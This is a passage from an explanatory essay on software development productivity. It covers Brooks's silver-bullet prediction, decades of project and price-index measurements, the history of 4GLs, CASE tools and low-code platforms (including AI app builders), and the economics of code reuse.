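Much of the variation comes from how researchers define coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which reviews several such studies, reports that coding takes 11 to 16 per cent of the week in surveys with many narrow categories, but more than 60 per cent in a study that counted activities such as debugging as coding. Reading overlaps with all these activities. *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) summarises a field study which found that developers spent 58 per cent of their time working out what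 programs do, and that senior developers spent less than junior ones.

The surveys also rely on people's memories. Kumar and colleagues got complete answers from only 8 per cent of the developers they invited, all at one company during a security drive. Meyer, Barton and colleagues (2018), in *The Work Life of Developers*, avoided some of these problems by recording what 20 developers at four companies did on their computers for an average of 11 workdays. Outside meetings, the developers switched activities after less than two minutes on average, so even a detailed log is hard to divide into kinds of work.

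Hours of coding are not the same as hours of accidental work. A programmer coding the delay before a boiler restarts might notice that nobody has decided what should happen if the power fails during the delay. Making that decision is essential work, even though a survey would record the time as coding. A meeting about why two build tools need different versions of the same library is accidental work. Reading old code to learn a tax rule is essential work, but reading it to understand a value the program didn't need to store is accidental by Moseley and Marks's definition.

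Coding, debugging and running tests took up 53 per cent of the week in the 2026 study. If all of that work were accidental, a tool that eliminated it would multiply productivity by roughly 2.1. In the 2024 survey, coding and debugging took up about 20 per cent, so eliminating them would multiply productivity by only about 1.25. A tenfold gain would also require far fewer hours of meetings and other work. Some of those hours might disappear anyway, because a project that needs fewer programmers needs less coordination.

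The shares can also change as tools improve. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82 per cent of participants said AI assistants had reduced the time they spent writing code, but on average they reported no reduction in time spent reviewing it.

### Verdicts in 1995 and 2007

Brooks said he would believe in a silver bullet when an independent user told him that it had made their software development ten times as productive. In 1995, nine years into his ten-year prediction, he noted that the cures promoted in 1986 and 1987 had not had the dramatic effects their promoters claimed.

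Brooks also quoted three experts who had seen many software projects. Capers Jones compared equivalent COBOL programs written ten years apart and believed that structured methods had made programmers three times as productive. Ed Yourdon saw people getting a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools. Tom DeMarco had seen no organisation achieve a tenfold gain, even from all the new techniques together, and told Brooks that his forecast had been too optimistic.

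These verdicts support the prediction, but two of them fit badly with Brooks's view of the accidental share. In 1986 he believed that conceptual work already took most of the time. By his formula, however, a threefold gain requires an accidental share of at least two-thirds, and a fivefold gain at least four-fifths. Either Jones and Yourdon were describing only part of the job, or the new methods and tools also reduced essential work, or Brooks had underestimated how much accidental work was left.

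Brooks returned to the question in 2007, at a panel in Montreal for the essay's twentieth anniversary. According to InfoQ's *No Silver Bullet Summary* (2008), he doubted that any single technique had brought a tenfold gain since 1996 either, but guessed that if one had, it was object-oriented programming. Bertrand Meyer, speaking from the audience, said that managers had used the essay as a reason to reject that technique. Brooks replied that a tool for accidental difficulties wouldn't solve the real problem, even if it made programmers two or three times as productive.

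Dave Thomas, who had worked on programming tools at IBM, thought the industry had added difficulties of its own. He said that most business systems did fairly simple things, but teams struggled to keep up with constantly changing components. He said they would have finished the same work with older mainframe tools. David Parnas credited much of the apparent progress to better hardware.

When the panel discussed how anyone would recognise a tenfold gain, Parnas described two people solving the same problem. One writes 2,000 lines in two days, and the other writes 500 lines in three. He asked which program people would prefer, especially if they had to maintain it.

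## What do sixty years of productivity measurements show?

The best project records suggest that programmers' output per hour grew by 2 or 3 per cent a year between the 1980s and the early 2000s. Other records from overlapping periods show no steady growth. Nobody has measured programmers' output in the same way over the full sixty years. The only series that long is the US government's price index for software, and much of the productivity growth in it comes from statisticians' assumptions.

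### Twenty-five years of Finnish projects

A Finnish company, STTF, collects records of software projects for businesses that want to compare or estimate their own. Members pay a yearly fee, discounted if they submit data. Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues analysed 602 of these projects from 1978 to 2003 in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*. They measured output in a variant of function points, which count what a program does for its users. STTF had recounted the older projects so that all followed similar rules.

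Projects from 1978 to 1994 produced 0.177 function points an hour on average, and those from 1997 to 2003 produced 0.233, about a third more. The midpoints of the two periods are 14 years apart, so productivity rose 2 per cent a year. But few of the early projects date from before the late 1980s, so the real gap is shorter and the rate may be closer to 3 per cent.

The gain was also uneven. After allowing for industry and type of project, Premraj and colleagues found that productivity rose until the early 1990s, fell until about 1997, then rose more slowly and levelled off.

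Ignoring differences between industries can hide productivity gains in these data. Productivity roughly doubled in banking and rose by 65 per cent in insurance, but hardly changed in manufacturing, where it was already much higher. Banks and insurers also supplied a growing share of the projects. If half the projects in a database came from manufacturers, at 0.34 function points an hour, and half from insurers, at 0.116, the average would be 0.228. If insurers then improved to 0.191 but grew to nine-tenths of the projects, the average would fall to 0.206, although neither industry had become less productive. An early version of the researchers' analysis missed the improvement after 1992 because it ignored industry.

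The company running a project accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in productivity, and the year for only 8 per cent. Premraj and colleagues noted that earlier studies, including one by Maxwell, Van Wassenhove and Dutta, had found similar results. Those three researchers also worked with the European Space Agency on a productivity database, which Greves, Schreiber and colleagues describe in *The ESA Initiative for Software Productivity Benchmarking and Effort Estimation*. Because companies differ this much, a database can appear to show a trend when a few companies have merely joined or left it.

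### Larger databases with no upward trend

The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG) collects project data from organisations that volunteer it. Jiang, Naudé and Comstock (2007), in *The Variation of Software Development Productivity 1995-2005*, studied 4,106 of its projects and found that productivity fluctuated with no consistent improvement. They attributed this to projects becoming larger and more complex. That can't be the whole explanation, because productivity growth also slowed among the Finnish projects, which tended to get smaller over time.

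The consulting firm QSM has records of more than 10,000 business software projects completed since 1980, representing over 250 million hours of work. An earlier QSM analysis, published in TechWell's *Long-Term Trends* (2015), found that productivity, project size and effort per project had all fallen. The average project lasted about two years in the early 1980s, but ten or eleven months from 1995 onwards.

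Smaller projects could explain part of the fall. Among the Finnish maintenance projects, a project half the size took only about 40 per cent less work, so output per hour was about 17 per cent lower. New development in Finland showed no such pattern, and these figures don't show how far the maintenance pattern applies to QSM's projects.

QSM's Productivity Index depends on how long a project lasts as well as on its output and effort. It covers detailed design, coding, testing and related work, but not requirements analysis or high-level design. A team could therefore raise its score if an extra month on requirements saved two weeks of coding, even though the whole job took longer. Because the index leaves out much of what Brooks called essential work, it can't show whether that work became faster. Outsiders can't easily check the trend because QSM keeps its project records private. The Finnish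 records aren't public either, but researchers can ask to use them.

### The projects that are missing

Companies choose whether to submit projects to these databases, and many keep poor records. Liebchen and Shepperd (2005), in *Software productivity analysis of a large data set and issues of confidentiality*, had access to more than 25,000 closed projects at one multinational company, but only 1,413 of them, less than 6 per cent, had complete enough data to use. The projects with good records were probably not typical of the rest.

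Failed projects are the most serious gap in the data. QSM notes that data on these projects are incomplete by definition, and that the people involved often prefer to conceal what happened. This gap could hide real progress. Suppose half of all projects failed in the 1980s and a quarter failed twenty years later, and that failures cost as much as successes. The industry would get 50 per cent more working software from the same effort, but a database of completed projects would show no change.

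Function points also leave out quality. A form for entering a customer's address may score the same number of points whether it runs on one office terminal or works on any phone, encrypts what the customer types and checks the address against a map. If programmers spend the time they save on such improvements, their output per hour appears unchanged.

### Pricing software that nobody sells

Government statisticians can estimate what businesses spend on software each year, but they need a price index to work out how much more software the money buys. The index is hardest to build for software that companies write for their own use, because it is not sold and so has no price.

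Moylan, in *Estimation of Software in the U.S. National Accounts*, explained how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis dealt with this in the early 2000s. The Bureau estimated spending from the number of programmers and systems analysts and their pay, plus their other costs. It assumed that they spent half their time on new software. The best available estimate was 62 per cent, from a study then twenty years old, but the Bureau chose a round 50 partly to show that the figure was approximate.

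The Bureau estimated the price of in-house software by combining changes in programmers' pay with changes in the cost of other inputs. Moylan acknowledged that this method "assumes that there are no changes in the productivity" of programmers. Statistics Canada also built an index from costs, giving labour a weight of 68.5 per cent.

If pay is the only cost, the effect is easy to see:

```
measured output = spending / price index
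                = (programmers × pay) / pay
                = programmers
```

For example, suppose ten programmers earn $50,000 each, and years later ten programmers earn $150,000 each and deliver twice as much software. Spending has risen from $500,000 to $1.5 million, but the index has also tripled, so measured output is unchanged. Measured output per programmer can't change, even if they deliver ten times as much software or half as much.

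*BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services* (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021), written by two Bureau officials, says that the Bureau knew about the problem and has revised the method twice. In 2003 it gave the price of packaged software a weight of 25 per cent in the index and reduced the weight of input costs to 75 per cent. If costs rise by 3 per cent in a year and packaged software gets 6 per cent cheaper, the index rises by 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 6 = 0.75 per cent. Because this is 2.25 points less than the rise in costs, programmers seem to have become about 2.25 per cent more productive, but the whole of that gain comes from the price of other companies' products.

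In 2018 the Bureau added an explicit productivity adjustment to the cost part of the index. It subtracted about 1.5 percentage points a year for 1997 to 2006 and 0.8 points after that. The larger figure matched productivity growth across American private business, which was close to what the Bureau had found in software project data. The smaller figure was a compromise between the two sources. Strassner and Wasshausen called the adjustment "imprecise and conservative".

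Software prices were nearly flat from 1985 to 2015. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, in-house software fell from 109.5 to 102.9 over that period, or 0.2 per cent a year. The figures for custom software, which companies commission from outside developers, are almost identical. Programmers' pay rose over those years, so flat prices don't mean that productivity stood still. But the difference between the growth in pay and the change in prices depends on the weights and adjustments that the Bureau chose.

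The same method would make a sudden change in productivity hard to detect. The in-house index fell by only 0.6 per cent between 2022 and 2024, as AI coding tools spread, but it would have fallen by about as much if those tools had doubled programmers' output. Only a change in packaged software prices or in the Bureau's adjustment would have affected the index much.

### Why packaged software got so much cheaper

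Packaged software has a price that statisticians can compare over time. They can follow the price of one product, or estimate how much buyers pay for each feature and adjust for the features a new version adds. Moylan reported that the first, simpler method tends to understate how fast quality-adjusted prices fall, so the Bureau subtracts about 3 percentage points a year from the measured price change.

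The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis index for packaged software fell from 756 in 1985 to 105 in 2015, or 6.4 per cent a year. Byrne and Corrado (2017), in *ICT Asset Prices*, thought this decline was too slow. Their index fell by 9 per cent a year from 1987 to 2004 and 7 per cent from 2004 to 2015. They subtracted about 4 points a year instead of 3 because later research on Microsoft and other desktop products had found faster price falls. They applied the same correction to software for large companies and servers, although they knew of no studies of those prices.

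Software packages can get cheaper without programmers working any faster, because more customers share the cost of writing them. If a program costs $1 million to write, 1,000 customers would each have to pay $1,000 to cover the cost, while 10,000 customers would each pay $100. The number of computer users grew enormously after 1985, so this effect was probably large.

For in-house and custom software, Byrne and Corrado found no change in price between 1963 and 1987 and a fall of about 2 per cent a year after that. The 2 per cent figure is faster than the official index, but it is an informed guess because they kept the Bureau's assumption that productivity in this kind of work grows half as fast as in packaged software.

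The most recent estimate, from Fleming's *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* (2024), is that software prices fell by 6.4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2021, compared with 2.0 per cent in the official figures. Fleming's model covers everything a company's software department uses, including cloud computing and open-source code as well as its own programmers, so some of the faster fall may come from cheaper or free inputs. Correcting the official figures for the faster fall would add only 0.1 percentage points a year to US economic growth.

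### Thirty years of programming and thirty years of hardware

These are the main series, with the Bureau's and other researchers' figures for computers at the end:

| Series | Period | Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish projects | 1978–2003 | Function points per hour | +2 to 3% |
| ISBSG projects | 1995–2005 | Development productivity | No consistent trend |
| QSM projects | Early 1980s to 2015 | QSM's productivity measure | Down |
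| All software, official | 1959–2025 | Price | −1.4% |
| In-house software, official | 1985–2015 | Price | −0.2% |
| Packaged software, official | 1985–2015 | Price | −6.4% |
| In-house and custom software, Byrne and Corrado | 1987–2015 | Price | about −2% |
| Packaged software, Byrne and Corrado | 1987–2015 | Price | −7 to −9% |
| All software, Fleming | 2015–2021 | Price | −6.4% |
| Computers, official | 1985–2015 | Price | −11.4% |
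| Computers, Byrne and Corrado | 1985–2015 | Price | −19.4% |

Small differences in yearly growth become large over thirty years. If the Finnish rate was 2.5 per cent a year and had lasted that long, output per hour would have grown by a factor of 2.1 (1.025³⁰), and a job that once took 100 hours would take 48.

For hardware, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* fell from 3,847 in 1985 to 100.9 in 2015. The index adjusts for improvements such as faster processors, so a dollar bought 38 times as much computing in 2015 as in 1985, a gain of about 13 per cent a year. If programming had improved as much, the 100-hour job would take less than three hours. By Byrne and Corrado's figures, computing per dollar rose more than 600-fold.

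Programming productivity is measured here per hour and computing productivity per dollar, which makes programming look better by comparison. If programmers' pay rises by 4 per cent a year and their output by 2.5 per cent, each function point costs more every year, while computing gets cheaper.

The comparison also depends on the period. According to official figures, computers were slightly more expensive in 2024 than in 2015, while in-house software was 14 per cent cheaper. Byrne and Corrado give good reasons to doubt the official computer prices. For example, from 2010 to 2015 the official price of personal computers fell exactly as fast as the average price businesses paid for one, which implies that the machines didn't improve. Byrne and Corrado's own index for all computers fell by 12.7 per cent a year over that period, while the official index fell by 1.6 per cent a year.

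The contrast is greater over a longer period. Since 1959, the official price of computing has fallen almost 8,000-fold, while the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* for all software has fallen only 2.5-fold. But the early software figures are weak evidence. According to Byrne and Corrado, the Bureau had no usable prices for early packaged software and assumed that they changed 0.6 times as fast as hardware prices. It priced most other software by its production costs, which assumes that programmers never got any faster.

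### How much of the slowness is real

The best evidence that poor measurement hides rapid growth is the Bureau's own experiment. Strassner and Wasshausen describe a trial price index that used function points from more than 8,000 observations of software projects between 2006 and 2013. The trial index fell by 10 to 25 per cent a year, depending on the version, while the published index rose by about 1 per cent. If the trial figures were right, software was getting cheaper about as fast as computers had.

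The Bureau tried dozens of models and decided that the results were too volatile to use. The price of a function point varied so much between projects that its officials doubted whether more points meant better software. Prices can also fall because companies hire cheaper contractors abroad, which does not raise output per hour. The trial shows how uncertain the official index is, but it is weak evidence that programmers' productivity was rising by 10 per cent a year, particularly when the ISBSG and QSM records show no such improvement.

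Unmeasured improvements in quality are a more plausible source of hidden growth. But for quality to close the gap with hardware, a function point in 2015 would have to represent about 18 times as much software as one in 1985 (38 divided by 2.1). The address form that works on any phone is surely better than the one on an office terminal, but 18 times seems far too much. If a function point came to represent three times as much software, which is already generous, productivity would have grown 6.3-fold over the thirty years instead of 2.1-fold, or about 6.3 per cent a year. The measurements would then be missing more than half of the growth in programming productivity, and hardware would still have improved six times as much.

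Growth of 6.3 per cent a year would multiply output by about 1.8 in ten years, and the unadjusted rate of 2.5 per cent would multiply it by about 1.3. Brooks had hoped that the improvements under way in 1986 would together bring a tenfold gain in ten years.

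## Why did design tools, program generators and low-code platforms fall short?

Since the 1970s, software companies have sold fourth-generation languages, CASE tools and low-code platforms, hoping these would replace most ordinary programming. All three made routine forms and reports quicker to build. But business systems also contain many odd rules that no toolmaker planned for, and programmers had to write those by hand, often working around the tool.

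### Describing the result instead of the steps

The name "fourth-generation language" (4GL) treats machine code, assembly and high-level languages such as COBOL as the first three generations. In a 4GL, the user describes a result and the system works out the steps. A request for May's pay by department might look like this in Focus, a 4GL for business data:

```
TABLE FILE PAYROLL
SUM HOURS PAY
BY DEPARTMENT
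IF MONTH EQ 'MAY'
END
```

To get the same report, a COBOL programmer would have to write code to open the file, read and sort the records, keep a running total for each department, and lay out the headings. Some products carried out such requests directly. Others, called application generators, translated them into a language like COBOL or C.

EDP Analyzer (1975), a newsletter for data-processing managers, expressed hope for languages in which the user "specifies what is to be accomplished rather than how it will be done". Managers were interested because they couldn't hire enough programmers. *End Users as Application Developers* (1979) proposed letting office staff build their own systems, so that "the programmer middle man is eliminated". EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981) reported that large and small companies were already trying this, with impressive benefits.

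The consultant James Martin made the best-known forecast in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982). He wrote that application development had hardly changed for 20 years, "but now a new wave is crashing in". He said the new languages promised to change "the entire fabric" of data processing, and he expected many programmers to resist. In 1985 the research firm INPUT forecast in its *Market Analysis* that the 4GL market would grow by 32 per cent a year for the rest of the decade, quadrupling in five years. But INPUT also asked, in a chapter heading of the same report, whether 4GLs were part of the problem.

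### Tests of 4GLs

*Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development* (Misra and Jalics, 1988) compared versions of the same application built in COBOL and in two fourth-generation languages (4GLs), dBase III and PC/Focus. Both 4GL versions needed less code than the COBOL version, but dBase III took less development time and PC/Focus took more. The COBOL program clearly performed best. Comparing only lines of code would have wrongly suggested that PC/Focus saved work.

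Two critics disputed the result at once. Sheidler (1988), who worked for the company that sold PC/Focus, replied that the part Misra and Jalics had found awkward needed only 31 lines if written properly. Mresse (1988), of Zurich University, questioned how the whole comparison was set up. If Sheidler was right, the test partly measured how well two people knew PC/Focus. But a company that switched to a 4GL would also have to rely on people who were new to it, so such difficulties are relevant.

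Middleton (1993), in *Computer Language*, interviewed 16 developers who had moved to a 4GL or considered it. He concluded that the benefits were unlikely to outweigh the drawbacks, which included the need for extra hardware, inflexibility and badly planned projects. In his view, the main influences on developers' productivity were social, not technical. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish these conclusions for the whole industry, but neither study found anything like the change Martin had forecast.

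Having end users write their own programs, without a professional programmer as the "middle man", had problems too. In the controlled experiments reported in *On end-user computing productivity* (1991), people who were not professional programmers generally wrote poor programs. They used an ordinary high-level language. A 4GL might have helped them with the syntax, but it would not have identified the cases they had forgotten.

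### From diagrams to code

Supporters of computer-aided software engineering (CASE) wanted it to do for software what computer-aided design had done for engineering drawings. For a payroll system, an analyst would draw a box labelled "calculate pay", with arrows for the hours going in and the payslip coming out. The analyst would also define each item of data in a dictionary. The tool could then check, for example, that the dictionary defined all the data the arrows carried.

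Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools for analysis and design were called "upper CASE", and those for building and testing were called "lower CASE". Integrated CASE, or I-CASE, joined them through a shared database called a repository. In principle, a team could change a design diagram and have the tool generate new code from it.

The US Defense Department had some of the highest hopes. It planned to make one integrated set of tools the standard for its software developers, and expected predictable schedules, fewer failed projects and a lot of shared code. The contract committed the department to only $20 million, but could have grown to more than $1 billion if it had taken up every option.

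Congress's auditors called the Defense Department's plan to adopt I-CASE "risky and premature" in GAO's *Defense Is Not Ready to Implement I-CASE Departmentwide* (1993). They found little evidence that CASE improved productivity or quality, and no tools on the market that could be integrated in the way the department required. The department had planned 28 pilot projects, but it chose small and medium-sized ones to show early success and encourage adoption, rather than to evaluate the tools thoroughly. The auditors also repeated an estimate that CASE failed in 80 per cent of the organisations that tried it. That figure came from industry experts quoted in a department briefing, so it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

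The department signed a ten-year contract with Logicon in April 1994. By December 1995 it had given up on a compulsory standard, GCN's *Defense drops bomb on lofty I-CASE plan* (1995) reported. The $670 million contract became a catalogue from which programmers could choose to buy separate tools. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, said that continuing as before would be "a waste of critical dollars".

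Integration was the plan's main attraction, but it had also slowed the project down. Any new product had to work with Logicon's own repository before Logicon could add it to the catalogue. The company spent nearly a year trying to add a set of Texas Instruments tools that many of the department's programmers already used. Paul Strassmann, who had championed the project as the Pentagon's chief information officer, complained to GCN that it had become "a bazaar where you can buy anything". He had wanted standard training and a common way of working, which a catalogue could not provide.

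### Tools left on the shelf

Many companies bought CASE tools and then hardly used them. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) cites a study which found that a year after their introduction, 70 per cent of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25 per cent were used by a single group, and only 5 per cent were widely used. In a separate survey of 63 leading organisations, 24 per cent were using CASE.

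Chris Kemerer thought the tools fell short partly because managers expected an immediate gain, when the first project with a new tool usually goes worse than the last one without it. One trade publication he cites advised planning for half the normal productivity for the first six months, normal productivity for the next six, and a gain of 30 to 50 per cent after that.

On those figures, a team loses three months of work in the first half-year. It needs another six to ten months to make that up once the gains begin, so it breaks even 18 to 22 months after starting. A manager who reviewed the tool after a year would see only a loss. However, forecasts of when productivity would return to normal ranged from six months to more than two years, and Kemerer found no published data to show which were right.

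The learning curve could lead people to abandon even a good tool, but much of the evidence that these tools were good was weak. Iivari (1995) described the existing research on their effectiveness as "entirely based on subjective, perceptual data". Some reported gains compared the actual time a project took with CASE to an estimate of the time it would have taken without it.

Granger and Pick (1991) ran a classroom experiment, reported in *Computer-Aided Software Engineering's Impact on the Software Development Process*, in which eleven teams of students wrote a program that tidies the layout of other programs. Four teams designed theirs with Excelerator, a popular CASE tool, and seven had no integrated CASE tool. An assessor who didn't know which teams had used Excelerator judged those teams' programs to be 44 to 75 per cent complete. Of the other seven programs, three were about a third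 complete, and four crashed and scored nothing. The Excelerator teams also spent less time logged on to the computer, 164 hours against 211 for the other teams.

This is the most favourable result for CASE, but the two groups took the course in different terms, and Granger and Pick did not assign students to the groups at random. The programs were also small, at 1,500 to 2,000 lines, while vendors designed the tools for large systems.

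### Fifty-seven projects at large companies

The best field evidence comes from Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer (1997), in *The effective use of automated application development tools*. They spent four years following more than 100 projects at 15 large companies in the United States and Canada, and analysed the 57 that finished. They counted function points themselves, using a common standard, and surveyed developers, managers and users.

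Greater use of CASE tools had no direct effect on labour cost per function point or on users' satisfaction. Projects that made more use of lower CASE tools were more likely to finish late. Teams used the tools less once they moved from design to building and testing, although generating code from designs was supposed to be one of the main benefits. Training lasted less than two days on average, and often took place months before anyone needed it.

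Guinan and colleagues had a more hopeful finding about teams that combined CASE with structured methods, which are systematic procedures for analysis and design. Tools and methods together accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in how managers rated the projects. This is the result behind the introduction's claim of a "50 percent performance improvement", but it does not show that the teams performed 50 per cent better. The same combination was associated with later delivery, and it did not significantly predict labour cost per function point.

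The researchers concluded that CASE magnified the differences between teams, helping those that were already well organised and adding to the confusion in others. That seems plausible, but teams chose how much to use the tools, so the study can't separate the effect of CASE from the kind of team that used it more. Some developers said they had avoided the tools because of the excitement about them. Martin was right to expect resistance, but the promises made about the tools had caused some of it.

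### A payroll rule with no setting

A program generator works well when a few settings describe the whole problem, which is one of the conditions Brooks gave for successful generators. Generators work less well for payroll because a few settings can't describe it.

Suppose a generator's overtime screen has one setting for the number of hours after which overtime begins and another for the overtime pay multiplier. A company can enter 40 hours and 1.5 without writing any code. An employee who earns $20 an hour and works 46 hours then gets 40 × $20 + 6 × $30 = $980.

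The company then agrees with a union that people called back to work less than eight hours after their last shift will get double pay for those hours. If four of the employee's six overtime hours fall under this rule, the correct pay is $1,020. The tool has no setting for the gap between shifts, so a programmer adds the rule to the overtime calculation in the generated code.

A year later, the company lowers the overtime threshold to 38 hours. An analyst changes the setting and generates the code again, which deletes the programmer's addition. The employee now gets $1,000 for the same week instead of $1,040. The programmer could have avoided this by changing the 40 to 38 directly in the code, but then the setting would still say 40, and the next person to rely on it would be wrong. Each direct edit to the code makes the diagrams and settings a less accurate description of the system, until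 the team stops trusting them and maintains only the code.

A tool that translated edited code back into a design would solve this, but it is much harder to build than a generator. In a review of 4GL products from about 1990, Tech Monitor gave top marks for performance to a Computer Associates generator that produced ordinary Fortran, COBOL or C. It also warned of maintenance problems, because there was no way to turn that code back into the 4GL.

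Toolmakers partly solved the problem by keeping handwritten code in separate files that the generator never changes, but programmers then have to understand the tool, the ordinary language and how the two connect. Toolmakers could also add a setting for every exception, but a tool with thousands of settings is about as hard to learn as a programming language.

A few exceptions can use up most of the gain. Suppose a system would take 100 hours to write by hand, and a generator cuts 80 of those hours to 8. If the exceptions, which make up the other 20 hours, take twice as long because the programmer has to fit them around generated code, the total is 48 hours. The generator is ten times as fast on four-fifths of the work, but the whole job goes only about twice as fast. If the exceptions took 4.6 times as long, the generator would save no time.

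### Spreadsheets and query languages

Martin was right that people not trained as programmers would write a great deal of software, but most of them wrote it in spreadsheets. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979. A spreadsheet user types a formula such as `=B2*C2` into a cell, and the program recalculates the answer whenever B2 or C2 changes.

Spreadsheets avoid the trouble with the payroll generator because the formula is the program, so there is no second copy in another language to keep consistent with it. A payroll clerk can add the call-back rule as another formula without first explaining it to a programmer. The drawbacks appear when the spreadsheet grows or other people depend on it, because a wrong formula looks just like a right one.

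SQL, the standard language for querying databases, also lets programmers describe results instead of steps. A programmer asks for every employee who worked more than 40 hours, and the database works out a fast way to find them. SQL succeeded partly because it wasn't meant to replace the rest of the program. Programmers put SQL queries inside programs written in ordinary languages, and use those languages for whatever SQL can't easily express.

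Generators have also done well in narrow fields. Yacc, for instance, still produces the part of a compiler that recognises the structure of a program. A programming language's grammar is far more regular than the rules of a payroll, and language designers write it down precisely before anyone runs the tool.

### Low-code platforms and AI

The research firm Forrester introduced the term "low-code" in 2014 for platforms on which people assemble applications from visual parts. A user drags boxes onto a form, connects them to a table of data, and draws what should happen when someone presses a button. The vendor usually also provides hosting, a login system and connections to other software, which CASE tools had left to the customer.

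Many platforms run the stored design directly and never give the customer code to edit, so the design can't diverge from the program. This makes exceptions harder to accommodate. If the platform has no block for comparing shift times, the customer has to attach ordinary code or do without the rule. Moving to another vendor may also mean rebuilding the application.

In 2021 the research firm Gartner forecast that 70 per cent of organisations' new applications would use low-code or no-code tools by 2025, up from less than 25 per cent in 2020. This was a more modest promise than Martin's but much harder to check, because an application counts as using low-code whether the platform provides all of it or a single approval form. Gartner also expected spending on these tools to reach $26.9 billion in 2023, so many customers evidently found them worth paying for, but neither figure measures how much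 work the tools saved.

AI that writes code now competes with the visual editors in low-code platforms. In June 2025 the website-building company Wix bought Base44, a start-up whose product creates applications from a written description, for about $80 million. That November, Microsoft previewed a version of Power Apps, its low-code platform, that also builds an application from a description. Customers no longer have to learn where to find a vendor's blocks and settings, although they may still want a platform's hosting and access controls.

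The change matters most for exceptions. An AI system that writes ordinary code doesn't need a setting for the gap between shifts, so a payroll clerk can ask for the call-back rule directly. The clerk still has to know that the rule exists and notice if the program applies it incorrectly. The old problem of keeping two copies consistent can also return. If the clerk's description says that overtime starts at 40 hours and someone later changes the code to 38, the description is out of date, just as CASE diagrams were when the code changed. An AI system can read the code and write a new description, which the Computer Associates generator could not do, but the code may not show whether 38 was a new policy or a mistake.

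## How much did reused and open-source code contribute?

Programmers can avoid writing the routine parts of a program by generating them automatically or by reusing existing code. Reuse has probably saved more work than any other change since FORTRAN. One of the best company records of reuse shows productivity gains of 40 and 57 per cent on two products. Estimates for open-source code, which anyone may use and change without paying, are much larger, but they depend on assumptions about what people would have done without it.

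### McIlroy's catalogue of parts

Brooks recommended buying software, and Cox wanted programmers to assemble it from interchangeable parts. Doug McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories had proposed a market in such parts in 1968, at a NATO conference on software engineering. In *Mass Produced Software Components*, McIlroy (1969) complained that people starting work on a compiler asked what table mechanism to build, never which existing one to use. Bell Laboratories had about 100 general-purpose computers from a dozen manufacturers, and each needed much the same supporting software.

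McIlroy wanted a catalogue from which customers could choose a part by its accuracy, speed, size and tolerance of bad input. For the sine function, he counted ten levels of precision, two kinds of arithmetic, five ranges of input and three degrees of error checking, or 300 versions in all. A company that wrote them one at a time would go broke, so he proposed generating them from a few adjustable models. He hoped a government would pay for a pilot factory, and thought delivery "by communication link" could make even very small parts profitable.

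Others at the conference had doubts. D'Agapeyeff saw no point in reusing tiny components. He argued that a programmer with a good description could code one quickly and adapt it to the system at hand, while finding out how to load somebody else's might take twice as long. Fraser had worked on a generator that could produce well over 500 different file management systems, far too many for his team to test.

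### Why company libraries disappointed

No such market appeared, and in the 1980s and 1990s many large organisations built libraries for their own programmers instead. The US Defense Department, which was spending more than $24 billion a year on software, planned a department-wide reuse programme. Congress's auditors reported in GAO (1993) that experts expected reusable code to cost 20 to 55 per cent more to write, and to pay off only after at least three uses. A project manager with a deadline had little reason to spend that extra money to benefit other projects. Developers also feared that other people's code would be slower or less reliable than their own.

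Reuse can fail at seven points, according to *Software Reuse*, a 1996 survey by Frakes and Terry. The programmer may not try to reuse anything, or the right part may not exist. If it does exist, it may be unavailable, hard to find, hard to understand, faulty, or impossible to fit into the new program. If each step went well 90 per cent of the time, reuse would succeed less than half the time (0.9 to the seventh power is 0.48).

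Morisio, Ezran and Tully (2002), in *Success and failure factors in software reuse*, studied 24 European projects that tried to introduce reuse between 1994 and 1997. About a third failed, although most of the companies wrote programs that had a lot in common. Managers of the failed projects often believed that a repository or object-oriented programming would be enough. Even where companies did adopt object-oriented methods to get more reuse, few saw productivity rise, according to Adolph (1999), in *Whatever Happened to Reuse?*

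Butler Lampson thought general libraries of small parts could never work. In *Software Components*, a 1999 talk he later published, he estimated that a reusable part costs three to five times as much as a good module written for one system. Different authors also make conflicting assumptions about memory, errors and data. The number of pairs of parts that can conflict rises from three with three parts to 45 with ten.

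Lampson thought that only giant components succeeded, such as operating systems, browsers and databases. They have enough customers to pay for good documentation, and a program needs only a few such components. Writing a replacement would also be too much work, since even 1 per cent of a 20-million-line system is 200,000 lines.

### Hewlett-Packard's gains

Hewlett-Packard (HP) made internal reuse work. Lim (1994), in *Effects of reuse on quality, productivity, and economics*, described two of the company's reuse programmes. Mohagheghi and Conradi (2007), in *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse*, a review of 11 industrial studies, give his main results:

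| | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code reused | 68% | 31% |
| Defects per thousand lines, new code | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Defects per thousand lines, reused code | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Gain in productivity | 57% | 40% |
| Return on the investment | 410% over 10 years | 216% over 8 years |

Lim, who worked for HP, said reused code had fewer defects because each project that used it had found and fixed some. Part of the difference may come from what programmers choose to reuse. In a study of NASA software, modules reused without changes were smaller than others and had simpler interfaces. Reuse at HP also took time to save money, with one product recovering its costs in the second year and the other in the sixth.

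### When a reusable part pays for itself

In 1989 John Gaffney and Thomas Durek published a simple formula for these costs:

```
C = 1 + R(b + E/n − 1)
```

*C* is the cost of a program, where writing all of it from scratch costs 1. *R* is the share of the program that is reused code. *b* is the cost of fitting reused code in, and *E* is the cost of making code reusable, both relative to the cost of writing ordinary code for one program. The programs that use the code share *E*, so it is divided by the number of uses, *n*.

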